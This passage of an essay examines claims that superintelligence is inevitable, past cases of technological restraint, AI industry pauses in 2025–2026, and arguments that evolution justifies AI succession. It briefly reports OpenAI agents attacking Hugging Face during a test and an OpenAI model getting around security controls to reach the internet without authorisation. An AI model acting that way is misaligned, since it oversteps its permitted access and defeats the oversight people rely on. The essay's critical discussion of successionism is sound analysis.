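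Fisher and Severini argue that belief in inevitability encourages the race that believers predict. Some of the people who spread the belief are also in the race. Fisher and Severini quote Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable". They think if people appreciated how uncertain such forecasts are, governments and others would have more room to influence what happens.

A self-fulfilling forecast can still be true. A government that recognizes the institute's prediction as self-fulfilling gains nothing by holding back if its rival still believes it. Depositors face the same problem in a bank run, and governments solved much of it by guaranteeing deposits, so that people no longer lost their savings by being last to withdraw. Inspections and penalties would similarly make it safer for governments to hold back in the race.

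Fisher and Severini's explanation also covers only part of AI progress. Kurzweil's small steps don't require anyone to believe in the Singularity. A company that needs better code will buy a program that writes it, even if its managers think superintelligence is nonsense. If everyone stopped believing in inevitability, companies would probably spend less on very long-term bets, but they would keep improving their products.

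### Evolution or economics

Sutton's argument, like Kurzweil's and Vinge's, does not need evolution to have a direction. Vinge comes closest to biology when he writes that the Singularity follows from "the humans' natural competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology". Natural selection probably made us competitive, but it also made us able to cooperate and keep promises, so we can't infer from our ancestry which of these will prevail. The game doesn't depend on ancestry either, since two pricing programs that had never evolved would make the same choices if they faced the same payoffs.

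Even if competition between companies or states is a kind of natural selection, people make the rules that decide which of them survive. In the version of the game without danger, an expected penalty of more than 1 for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a penalty of more than 2 would be enough. Companies that held back would then do better than those that raced.

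Sutton describes succession as a break with biological evolution. He told Patel that plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He expects AI systems to design their successors instead, and thinks they may not replicate at all.

Heilbroner thought technological determinism was a problem specific to one period, when markets had made technical change seem like an impersonal force and the institutions for controlling it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On his account, technology seems unstoppable because those institutions are weak, not because of natural selection.

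## What the record of technological restraint shows

People have sometimes held back from building powerful technologies they could have built. If they always built what they could, we would have good reason to expect superintelligence eventually. Restraint means delaying, limiting or abandoning a technology that is feasible and that someone has a real incentive to pursue. Leaving a perpetual-motion machine unbuilt doesn't count, because such a machine can't work, and neither does declining to make a machine that nobody wants.

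A delay shows that people can change when a technology arrives. A change of direction, such as the switch from embryos to skin cells in stem cell research, shows that they can choose how to develop it, though they may still end up with the same capability. Only lasting abandonment counts against the claim that a technology will arrive eventually, and a defender of inevitability can always reply that a technology abandoned for fifty years could still be developed later.

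Temporary restraint can still be valuable, just as a heart operation can be worthwhile even though the patient will eventually die. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any delay that can't be permanent as if it were no delay at all.

### Looking for cases

Grace lists technologies that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. She guesses that these technologies have substantial economic value. The list includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In medicine, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace did not estimate what each technology was worth or choose her cases systematically.

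Grace's follow-up, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, uses a stricter definition. It looks for cases where people gave up something valuable because of harm that would not directly affect them. Forgoing superintelligence may not require such selflessness, since a machine that escaped control would endanger its builders too. Grace notes that the world needs no treaty to keep people from eating sand, because almost nobody wants to.

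Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, gives a broader survey in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), describing dozens of delayed or abandoned technologies, from nuclear-powered aircraft to an early Soviet internet. He later put his longlist at about 160 candidates and said that many needed much more analysis.

Some apparent cases of technological restraint probably aren't restraint. Weavers worked for 5,000 years without the flying shuttle, which speeds up weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but petrol cars could also travel much further without stopping.

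Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because we remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they only planned. He may be right, but he and Grace both looked for cases of restraint, so their lists can't show how often it succeeds. For that, we would also need to know how often people tried it and failed. The lists do refute the claim that people pursue every valuable technology as fast as they can. To judge whether restraint might work for AI, we have to look at how it worked in particular cases.

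### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. They hoped to understand genes and make medicines such as insulin, and whoever succeeded first would become famous. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

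In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have copied DNA from animal viruses in bacteria. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits, and for some others required weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

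As far as anyone knows, no scientist broke the 1974 pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments, but the main pause lasted only about seven months. The later rules did not work perfectly. A San Francisco team working on the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved, and destroyed the resulting bacteria in 1977. The institutes began to relax the rules a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened, and by 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by bacteria.

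Asilomar shows that scientists can stop promising work before anyone gets hurt, and restart it more carefully. They never meant to abandon the technology. Restraint was also easier for them than it is for AI developers, because most of them depended on public grants and the biotechnology industry hardly existed (Genentech, one of its first companies, was founded in 1976).

### Cloned and edited babies

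Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Some infertile couples and bereaved parents would have liked to clone a person, and a clinic that succeeded would have become famous. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and elsewhere a doctor who tried it would have risked professional disgrace. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof, and nobody has verified a human clone in the nearly thirty years since Dolly.

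The restraint on human cloning is impressive, but cloning a person would also be difficult and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned macaques in 2018, they used about 60 surrogate mothers to get two healthy monkeys. Demand is also limited, because fertility clinics can already help most people who want a child.

Editing the genes of embryos is easier, and someone has done it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to do this until its safety was clear and society broadly agreed to it. A third edited child had been born by the time a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

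Grace uses human genetic modification as an example of restraint without an explicit international agreement, since few have pursued it even though it might make them more competitive. He Jiankui's experiment shows that disapproval can't stop everyone. But the practice did not become normal afterward, and no one else has publicly announced the birth of an edited child. That may change, since several American start-ups said in 2025 that they were working toward editing embryos.

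A society can tolerate an occasional breach of a ban if each one does limited harm. A Chinese court could punish He Jiankui after he had created gene-edited babies, and the rest of the world could carry on as before. If a superintelligence escaped control, punishment might come too late, so a ban would have to prevent even the first breach.

### Biological weapons

Armies wanted biological weapons because a small amount of anthrax or plague can kill many people cheaply. The United States developed them for more than 25 years, until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. His advisers thought that germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and that America's nuclear weapons already deterred its enemies. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to kill huge numbers of people cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature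 in 1972, banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

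The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for over fifty years, and no state has openly used biological weapons in war during that time. But the Soviet Union violated it for almost two decades, and the United States could not prove it. The United States complied anyway, largely because it did not think it needed the weapons. A government that believed superintelligence would decide who ruled the world could hardly tolerate such cheating by a rival.

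### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared, even though states strongly wanted them. In March 1963, when four countries had them, he said he feared that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them.

Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that states abandoned most of them. Ten countries have built their own bombs, counting South Africa, which made six and then dismantled them. That leaves 21 to 28 programmes that never produced a bomb, or between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total. Some countries only considered a programme, which is easier to give up than one already under way, and leaving them out would lower the proportion.

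Governments used several methods to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Exporting countries restricted sales of nuclear equipment. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build a bomb, and put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea to end their weapons programs. Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

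These methods failed to stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also did not keep the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

Kennedy meant his forecast as a warning, and it may have helped prevent the outcome it described by encouraging governments to act. Predicting a race can therefore help prevent one as well as cause one. But non-proliferation limited how many countries had the bomb after someone had invented it. The United States built the first bomb about three years after the Manhattan Project began, and nobody managed to stop it. If one superintelligence is enough to transform the world, preventing that would require everyone to hold back, and this record is better evidence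 that rivals can hold back than that everyone can.

### Mirror life

Scientists are now trying to stop mirror bacteria from being created before anyone has made one. Many biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves, and the proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of these molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. If it escaped, it could spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support attempts to create them.

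Some of these scientists had been working toward mirror cells. The case resembles superintelligence more closely than the others, because a single escape could cause a catastrophe. But it is too early to call the restraint a success. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so we would not expect one in 2026 even if everyone had ignored their warning. They also gave up fairly little, since chemists can make individual mirror molecules for drugs without creating a mirror cell.

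### What carries over to AI

Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable can object that people mostly gave up technologies they didn't want very much. This is partly right, because a substitute was available in each of the long-lasting cases. Nixon had nuclear weapons instead of biological ones, infertile couples had other treatments, and America's allies had its protection instead of their own nuclear weapons.

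Less capable AI can partly substitute for superintelligence. A hospital that wants better diagnoses can buy a program that reads scans, and doesn't need a machine that surpasses humans at everything. People could therefore give up superintelligence and keep many of the benefits of AI. This substitution works less well for a state that wants to be stronger than its rivals, because a less capable system won't give it that advantage if a rival has a better one.

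Maas accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned projects had to run for years before they earned anything, whereas AI companies can sell each new model. A single institution often controlled the abandoned technology, so one decision could end it, but many companies and countries develop AI. The public was also less averse to AI when Maas wrote in 2022 than it had been to the abandoned technologies.

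Large data centres are harder to hide than biological weapons programmes, because an outsider can't easily tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. However, developers may not always need large data centres, and a thief can copy a finished model but not a uranium enrichment plant.

Everyone can recognise the birth of a cloned child, but developers could disagree for months about whether a new model was superintelligent. A reliable ban would probably have to prohibit some systems that might have been safe.

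How long restraint has to last depends on its purpose. Seven months would be far too short to prevent superintelligence altogether, but it might help make AI safer if developers used the time well.

### Pledges and pauses in 2025 and 2026

The first large campaign to slow AI down had little effect. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading company announced such a pause. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it doesn't bind developers.

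Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Vinge's argument about competition predicts this behaviour.

The mood changed in the summer, after AI agents from OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because a more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. His essay links to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of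 leading AI companies.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The chief executives of OpenAI and xAI expressed support, but Elon Musk of xAI added that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public instead. That might prevent misuse, but it would not slow an intelligence explosion, which depends on how developers use their models internally.

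OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, after one of its models got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came at a "real competitive cost", and reports that OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

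Governments were less willing to slow AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that a Chinese state newspaper called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. In late September, CBS News quoted Trump as saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yet that same week the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The agreement doesn't limit what either country may build, but it could make later limits easier because the two countries would already be sharing information about accidents and have a place to discuss inspections.

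On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, while smaller-scale research continued.

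Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Amodei wants a law that would make this wait 60 to 90 days. If each generation took 90 days to build and all work stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait would double it. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

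A fixed wait matters more as AI development speeds up. If a model could help produce its successor in ten days, a 14-day wait would more than double the time between them. By Ord's argument, the wait would also rule out growth that reaches infinity, but not very fast growth.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI suggested requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. That is a stronger commitment than a pause, but Anthropic's change of policy in February shows that a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome.

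Neither company has agreed to stop for good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, and thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but he doubts that companies in the race should set its speed.

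Anthropic and OpenAI both put off valuable work and neither collapsed, which disproves the claim that a leading AI company can never survive a pause. But surviving a short pause doesn't show that a company could survive a much longer one. Anthropic was also in a comfortable position, since UA.News reports that it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced the delay.

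The pauses also do not show that AI progress overall slowed. Phoenix's Chinese-language report cites the *Financial Times* as saying that Google DeepMind had begun to release models faster, partly because AI was helping to develop them. Even if every company had copied Anthropic's six-week delay, a forecast of superintelligence for the middle of 2028 would have moved only to August of that year. A harder test would be whether a company kept waiting after a rival overtook it, or whether governments made every company wait. In early December 2026, Amodei's longer waiting period was still a proposal.

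## Whether evolution can tell us what to do

A forecast can be certain and still not tell anyone how to act. Doctors know that all their patients will die one day, and they don't conclude that they ought to speed things up. To get from the course of evolution to a duty, a defender of the directive needs the authority premise, the claim that where evolution is heading is where we ought to go. Written out, the argument is short:

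1. Evolution tends toward greater intelligence.
2. We ought to advance whatever evolution tends toward.
3. Therefore, we ought to advance greater intelligence.

The argument is valid. The biological evidence gives its first premise little support, but we can grant it for now and ask why we ought to advance whatever evolution tends toward. People who make the argument quickly tend to leave this assumption out, perhaps because it looks much less convincing when stated.

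### From "is" to "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed this kind of omission in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morality would describe God or human affairs and then suddenly start telling people what they ought to do. Hume wanted them to explain the change, because a claim about what we ought to do is different in kind from a claim about what is the case. A farmer who learns that a river floods every spring still doesn't know whether to build a wall, because that also depends on whether he wants to protect his crops or let the flood leave its mud on his fields.

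A rule that we ought to advance whatever evolution tends toward would connect facts about evolution to a duty, but it would also have the strange result that we ought to die out. Biologists estimate that more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, so evolution leads to extinction much more dependably than to intelligence. A defender who replies that only the tendency toward intelligence counts needs a reason for picking that tendency, presumably that intelligence is good, and could give that reason without mentioning evolution.

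In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made a related criticism of Herbert Spencer, the Victorian writer who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". Spencer had written that the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct. Moore accused him of the "naturalistic fallacy", the mistake of treating goodness as the same thing as some natural property. If "good" just meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But it is a sensible question, and some people answer no. Moore admitted that Spencer might not have meant this, because elsewhere Spencer judged conduct by the pleasure it brings. In that case evolution would at most be evidence, possibly poor, of where to find pleasure.

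Ten years before Moore's book, the biologist T. H. Huxley made a similar point in his Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). Although he was Darwin's best-known public defender, he denied that evolution could teach us right from wrong, because our cruel feelings evolved just as our kind ones did, so a murderer follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He thought moral progress depended on combating the struggle for existence. In an introduction added the following year, he compared a civilised society to a garden, which lasts only as long as the gardener keeps out the weeds.

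The American philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that gardeners are part of nature too. This is a fair criticism of Huxley, who made ethics sound like a war against nature, and it is an even stronger objection to the directive. If everything people make continues evolution, so do the laws they make. A treaty banning superintelligence would be as much a product of evolution as the machine it banned, so we couldn't choose between them by asking which one continued evolution.

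Huxley's grandson Julian, also a biologist, was more hopeful. In his essay *Transhumanism* (1957), he compared humanity to someone suddenly made managing director of evolution without having asked for the job. He argued that we were already determining the future of life on Earth, so we should do it deliberately and find out how much better human life could become. But a managing director still has to choose the company's goals, and he can't derive them from its past growth. Julian Huxley's own plan was fairly cautious by today's standards, and it doesn't sound like a call for humans to make way for machines. He described transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

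Many philosophers now think Moore's test proves less than he believed. For thousands of years people knew what "water" meant without knowing that water is H₂O. They could sensibly have asked whether it was, and the answer would have been yes. So even if "good" doesn't mean the same as any scientific term, goodness may still be a natural property that we can investigate. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd suggested that goodness consists of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, together with whatever helps these things support each other. On a view like this, Hume's gap is less of a problem, because the fact that a child is starving is already a reason to feed her.

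This may be the best reply to Hume, and it could well be right, but it doesn't justify the directive. Chemists accepted that water is H₂O because this explained how water behaves. To defend the authority premise in the same way, someone would have to show that being further along an evolutionary trend explains what makes good lives good. Modern horses have fewer toes than their ancestors, but nobody thinks this makes their lives better. If Boyd is right, whether we should build superintelligence depends on how well it would meet people's needs, and perhaps machines' needs if they have any.

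### Contraception

Facts about functions can also supply standards. A heart is for pumping blood, so a heart that can't pump is a bad heart. Biologists often explain the heart's function by its history. Animals have hearts today because hearts that pumped blood kept earlier animals alive. By the same reasoning, if selection made humans for anything, it was for leaving descendants. It can't have made us for building greater minds, because none of our ancestors had more children by building a superintelligence.

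People often ignore this function. Selection gave most of us a desire for sex and a fondness for children, rather than a wish to leave as many descendants as possible. Those desires had much the same effect as such a wish until reliable contraception became available. Hundreds of millions of people now use contraception because they want a career, can't afford another child or don't want one. The United Nations (2022) estimated in *World Population Prospects* that about two-thirds of people live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population steady.

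If evolution could create duties, a duty to reproduce would surely be among them. Natural selection favours reproduction by definition, while biologists dispute whether it favours intelligence. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a couple who stop at one child have neglected an evolutionary duty. The Catholic Church teaches that contraception goes against the natural purpose of sex, but it attributes that purpose to God, not to natural selection.

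A defender can argue that if the wish for a large family is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants and the wish will spread over time. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what later generations will want, and it doesn't give a woman who wants one child today a reason to have five.

An evolutionary origin doesn't discredit a value either. To Kurzweil, the feeling that human beings are fine as they are is nostalgia, and someone could add that loyalty to our own species is only an evolved bias. But curiosity and the wish to improve things, which lead people to build intelligent machines, presumably evolved too. If an evolved origin were enough to dismiss loyalty to humans, it would also be enough to dismiss enthusiasm for replacing them.

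### Disobeying the directive

In his 2001 interview with Edge, Kurzweil used the word "imperative" for at least three things: the hold that the idea of technological progress has on our society, the economic pressure on companies to improve their products, and the moral case for relieving suffering. Only the moral case can tell us what we ought to do. A hungry man may feel strong pressure to steal someone's lunch without having a duty to do so.

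The same ambiguity creates a dilemma for the directive. If people can't disobey it, there is no point in urging them to obey. If they can disobey it, they can reasonably ask why they should go along with evolution, and telling them that evolution is heading that way doesn't answer the question.

Opponents of the ancient Stoics argued that if fate has already settled whether a sick man will recover, he needn't call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that fate may include the doctor, so that the man recovers because he calls one. In the same way, superintelligence might be inevitable partly because some people will successfully urge others to build it, and the urging would then have a point. This answers the charge of pointlessness well, but the sick man calls the doctor because he wants to get well, and people who hear the case for superintelligence still need a reason to want it.

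Elon Musk has argued more directly from inevitability to action. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026) reports an interview he gave *The Economist* in July. He put the chance that AI contributes to human extinction at 10 to 20%, and concluded that because nobody can realistically stop the technology, it is better to keep building it and hope for abundance. That follows only if his taking part improves the odds. Otherwise, an arms dealer could justify selling guns on the grounds that someone else would sell them if he didn't. Musk may believe that his company would build a safer machine than its rivals. That would give him a reason to continue, but the reason would rest on his company's merits, not on evolution.

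### Welcoming our successors

Vox defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is our "rightful heir" and could become morally superior to us, so we should hand the world over to it even if that means we go extinct. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, quotes this definition in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026).

Richard Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable, also encouraged Patel's listeners to feel good about it. He asked them to set aside their human perspective and take "the point of view of the universe". He sees a history in which dust formed stars, stars and their planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. He thinks we should be proud of our part in it. He also considers humanity's record poor and warned against feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first.

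The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had used the same phrase in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he wrote that, from the point of view of the universe, no one's good matters more than anyone else's. This principle of impartiality protects people as much as machines, and it doesn't rank the stages of cosmic history. Sutton sees designed minds as a great achievement, but that is his own judgement, and the universe has no mind with which to share it. He partly admitted this when he told Patel that we can regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified, and that "it's our choice".

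Patel doubted that thinking of AIs as family would settle much. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. When Sutton said he was open to change because the present is pretty bad, Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also change, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar should have asked what kind of change it would bring. He suggested that we treat AI as sensible parents treat their children, whose careers they don't plan but whom they teach to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

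Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton also thought it aggressive to insist that the future go the way one wants, because people who want different futures will come into conflict. He has a point, but building a successor to humanity also forces one plan for the future on everyone else.

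Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly objected on moral grounds to people who resist succession by digital life. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a late-night argument at a party in which Page told Elon Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page accused Musk of speciesism for favouring carbon-based life over silicon-based life. The best-known accounts come from Musk and other guests, not from Page, so the details may be unreliable.

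Speciesism, a term the philosopher Peter Singer popularized in *Animal Liberation* (1975), means giving less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species. If a machine can suffer, its suffering probably matters, and it would be wrong to ignore it because the machine is made of silicon. But giving machines' interests equal weight is not a reason to replace humans with them. People who oppose racism want families of every race to be able to live on their street, but they don't ask the current residents to give up their homes.

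A successionist could answer that the machines might be so much happier, wiser and kinder than we are that a world of them would be better, even if everyone's interests count equally. This argument at least concerns what would be good. The interviewer Daniel Faggella takes a similar approach in a series on his podcast *The Trajectory* about what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity. Anyone who asks that question accepts that some successors would be unworthy, even if evolution produced them.

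One critic of successionism compares it to an offer to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more fragrant than real ones. Anyone who accepted would get more of every quality they had listed but lose whatever they had forgotten. Maximising a single measure of value can go wrong in the same way. If we valued complexity above everything else and measured it by the length of the shortest complete description, we would have to prefer random noise to a symphony, because noise has no patterns to shorten its description.

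Some readers replied that plastic plants are just a bad replacement, and we can easily imagine a better forest, with taller trees, more kinds of animal and no mosquitoes. They are right that replacement isn't always a loss. But a forester who dislikes the new forest can plant another one, whereas humans couldn't reverse their own extinction.

Torres thinks that the attention to AI successionists hides a larger group in Silicon Valley, who hope to become posthuman themselves rather than be displaced by machines. They would do this by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Some expect ordinary humans to live on beside these new beings, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds it implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources that posthumans could use. This may be too pessimistic, since people protect plenty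 of animals that are no use to them. But the survival of those animals now depends largely on us, and many species have died out.

Torres (2026) adds in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over, and that those who look forward to an AI-run world haven't thought hard about how the transition would go. "Practically none" is a guess, but the objection would still matter if only half of humanity opposed a takeover. Sutton would also have to take it seriously, because he wants change to be voluntary.

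### Musk's bootloader

In a post on X on 5 October 2026, which Torres reproduces, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands control to it. Musk had used the same image to express a worry in August 2014, in a post that began "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader", according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*.

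Many readers took Musk's new post as a call for machines to replace us. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to bring this about. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) gives a "rough translation" of the post, in which humanity fulfills its cosmic purpose by building an AI that tramples us on its way to the stars. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk now presents what he once warned about as a possible success but is still concerned about safety.

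Musk's condition doesn't mention humans, so a universe full of machines, with no people, would meet it. But he didn't write that humans should die out, or that spreading superintelligence is the only kind of success.

Musk's other statements conflict on how much human survival matters to him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had the impression that Musk wasn't very concerned about it as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent, though this is a paraphrase. Two weeks after the bootloader post, Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could hardly stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence. "So I hope the AI is nice to us," he added, as Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports. This presumably means he hopes humans will survive. Musk most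 likely expects humans to lose control, would like them to survive, and would count the spread of superintelligence as a success either way.

Comparing humans to a bootloader does not show that our purpose is to start a machine civilisation. A bootloader has a purpose because a programmer wrote it to start something else. Unless someone made humans with a similar plan in mind, we can start a machine civilisation without that being our purpose, just as a spark can start a forest fire without existing to do so.

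### Where competition could lead

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argued that evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent systems while eliminating every kind of being we care about. He was questioning the assumption, usual among people who welcome the next stage of evolution, that it would contain something worth having.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people have uploaded their minds to computers and can buy modules for specialised mental tasks. A module that does arithmetic or negotiates contracts may work better than the same part of a human mind, so people who want to stay competitive replace one part after another. In the end the economy might consist of highly capable modules that trade with each other, with no one left who feels anything. Such a society would be far more advanced than ours, but Bostrom described it as, in a sense, uninhabited.

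In his other scenario, the competitors may still be conscious, but they do nothing except work. Humans spend a lot of time on music, jokes, friendship and play. Bostrom suggested that some of these activities evolved partly because they showed others that a person was healthy and clever, and that they could stop being useful once there were easier ways to show this. Suppose one group keeps its hobbies and grows by 1% a year, while an equally large group gives them up and grows by 2%. After 500 years, the first group would be about 145 times its original size but make up less than 1% of the combined total. If resources then ran short, the first group could disappear.

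Bostrom didn't predict that either scenario would happen. Consciousness may turn out to be necessary for high intelligence, in which case competition would preserve it. But if consciousness disappeared, we might not notice. Kurzweil expected that by 2030 machines would convincingly claim to have feelings, and he said no scientific test could show whether they do. A world of unconscious machines could therefore look like a triumph of evolution to anyone who judged it by intelligence.

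Bostrom concluded that people might have to control evolution to keep what they value. They could tax activities that are competitive but worthless and subsidise the ones that make life good. Under some conditions, he thought, only a globally coordinated policy would work, because any region that opted out could outgrow the rest. But an authority strong enough to enforce such a policy could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Bostrom and Kurzweil both expect intelligence to keep evolving, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether to control it.

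### Other reasons to build superintelligence

There are better reasons for building superintelligence than evolution. Kurzweil himself gave one when he argued that we can't tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling research that could save them because terrorists might misuse the same knowledge. This moral argument would be just as strong if evolution had no direction. People can also reject it on moral grounds, by weighing the lives a technology would save against the lives it would endanger.

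We can do that calculation roughly. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, so that each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, the lower end of Musk's range, the delay would only have to reduce it by about a fourteenth. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for caution, and the possibility that a delay would let a more reckless developer get there first.

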